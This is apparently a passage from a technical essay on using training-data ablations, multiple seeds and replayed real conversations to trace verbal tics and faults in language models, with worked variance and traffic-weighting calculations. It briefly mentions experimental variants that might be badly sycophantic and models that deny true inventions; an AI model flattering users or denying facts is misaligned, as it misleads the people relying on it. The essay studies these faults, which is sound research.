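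An ablation on a smaller model costs less, but the smaller model may not have the habit. Peng and colleagues' 12 open checkpoints, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, used the Mandarin construction at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, and ten of them were below the human rate of 0.94. The commercial models ranged from 2.38 to 8.68. Likewise, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B never picked "serendipity" in 50 tries at any stage. If OLMo 3 7B had acquired the habit as strongly as the 32B model did in SFT, the chance of seeing none in 50 tries would be about 1 in 2,000. Removing the suspected data from the smaller model's training would have shown no effect, and someone might have wrongly concluded that the data wasn't the cause.

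Later training can also change an ablation's result. Murray and colleagues followed several of Tülu 3's behaviors from SFT through DPO and reinforcement learning. The later stages strengthened some behaviors and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. Their data ablations did not include the full training pipeline, so the size of the effects in a finished model is uncertain.

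Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason. They used SFT to give a model a strong preference for one group's opinions, then continued training on balanced data. A second round of SFT brought the model close to neutral, but balanced DPO left most of the preference in place. In some sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of opinions could restore neutrality. The same early dataset could therefore have a negligible effect on one company's finished model and a large effect on another's.

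Finally, the choice of test prompts can distort the result. Murray and colleagues' models denied true inventions less often when other conversation came before the question, even if that conversation contained more denials. Anthropic's published system prompts also reduced similar faults in Claude models. An ablation that used only short, bare questions could therefore exaggerate how much a dataset matters to users. It could also understate a dataset's effect on goblin metaphors, since one-line questions leave little room for them.

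### Replaying real conversations through the variants

A developer can solve the prompt problem by replaying recorded conversations through the models from its ablation. The requests then come from real use, and the models differ only in the chosen component and seed. Nobody outside the company has to talk to an experimental model, which matters if a variant might be badly sycophantic.

Anthropic could have used this approach to study relationship advice, where it said it couldn't make causal claims without a counterfactual. The counterfactual would be a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic relationship scenarios. Running both versions through the same conversations would show how much the scenarios improved relationship advice, and whether they also accounted for the improvement on other topics.

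The combination also shows how much a component matters across the whole product. If slice *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the traffic and the component changes the behavior's rate there by *d*ₖ, the overall effect is

*D* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ.

Suppose that turning off the Nerdy reward removed 2,000 goblin mentions per 100,000 responses under the Nerdy prompt and 20 per 100,000 elsewhere. With Nerdy accounting for 2.5% of responses, the overall reduction would be 0.025 × 2,000 + 0.975 × 20 = 69.5 per 100,000. About 28% of that reduction would come from conversations where the reward never applied. OpenAI could then tell how much of the problem was due to transfer, which it can't establish from its traffic figures or its reward audit.

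Replaying more conversations is no substitute for training more models. If a behavior has a rate of *p*, its rate varies between seeds with standard deviation *σ*, and each of *n* models per version answers *m* conversations, the standard deviation of the estimated effect is about

√[2(*σ*² + *p*/*m*) / *n*].

Suppose a behavior occurs 30 times per 100,000 responses, with a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000 between seeds. With three models per version and 100,000 responses from each, the estimated difference between two versions would have a standard deviation of about 9 per 100,000. Collecting ten times as many responses from the same models would reduce it only to about 8. Training ten models per version, still with 100,000 responses from each, would reduce it to about 5.

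Few developers will train 20 large models to explain a verbal tic. Developers can instead use the traffic breakdown and the audits to choose one or two components, then start with a few seeds, which is enough to detect a large effect. Detecting a small effect would take many more runs. For a tic as mild as "little goblin", it may be cheaper to remove every suspected component without learning which one caused it.
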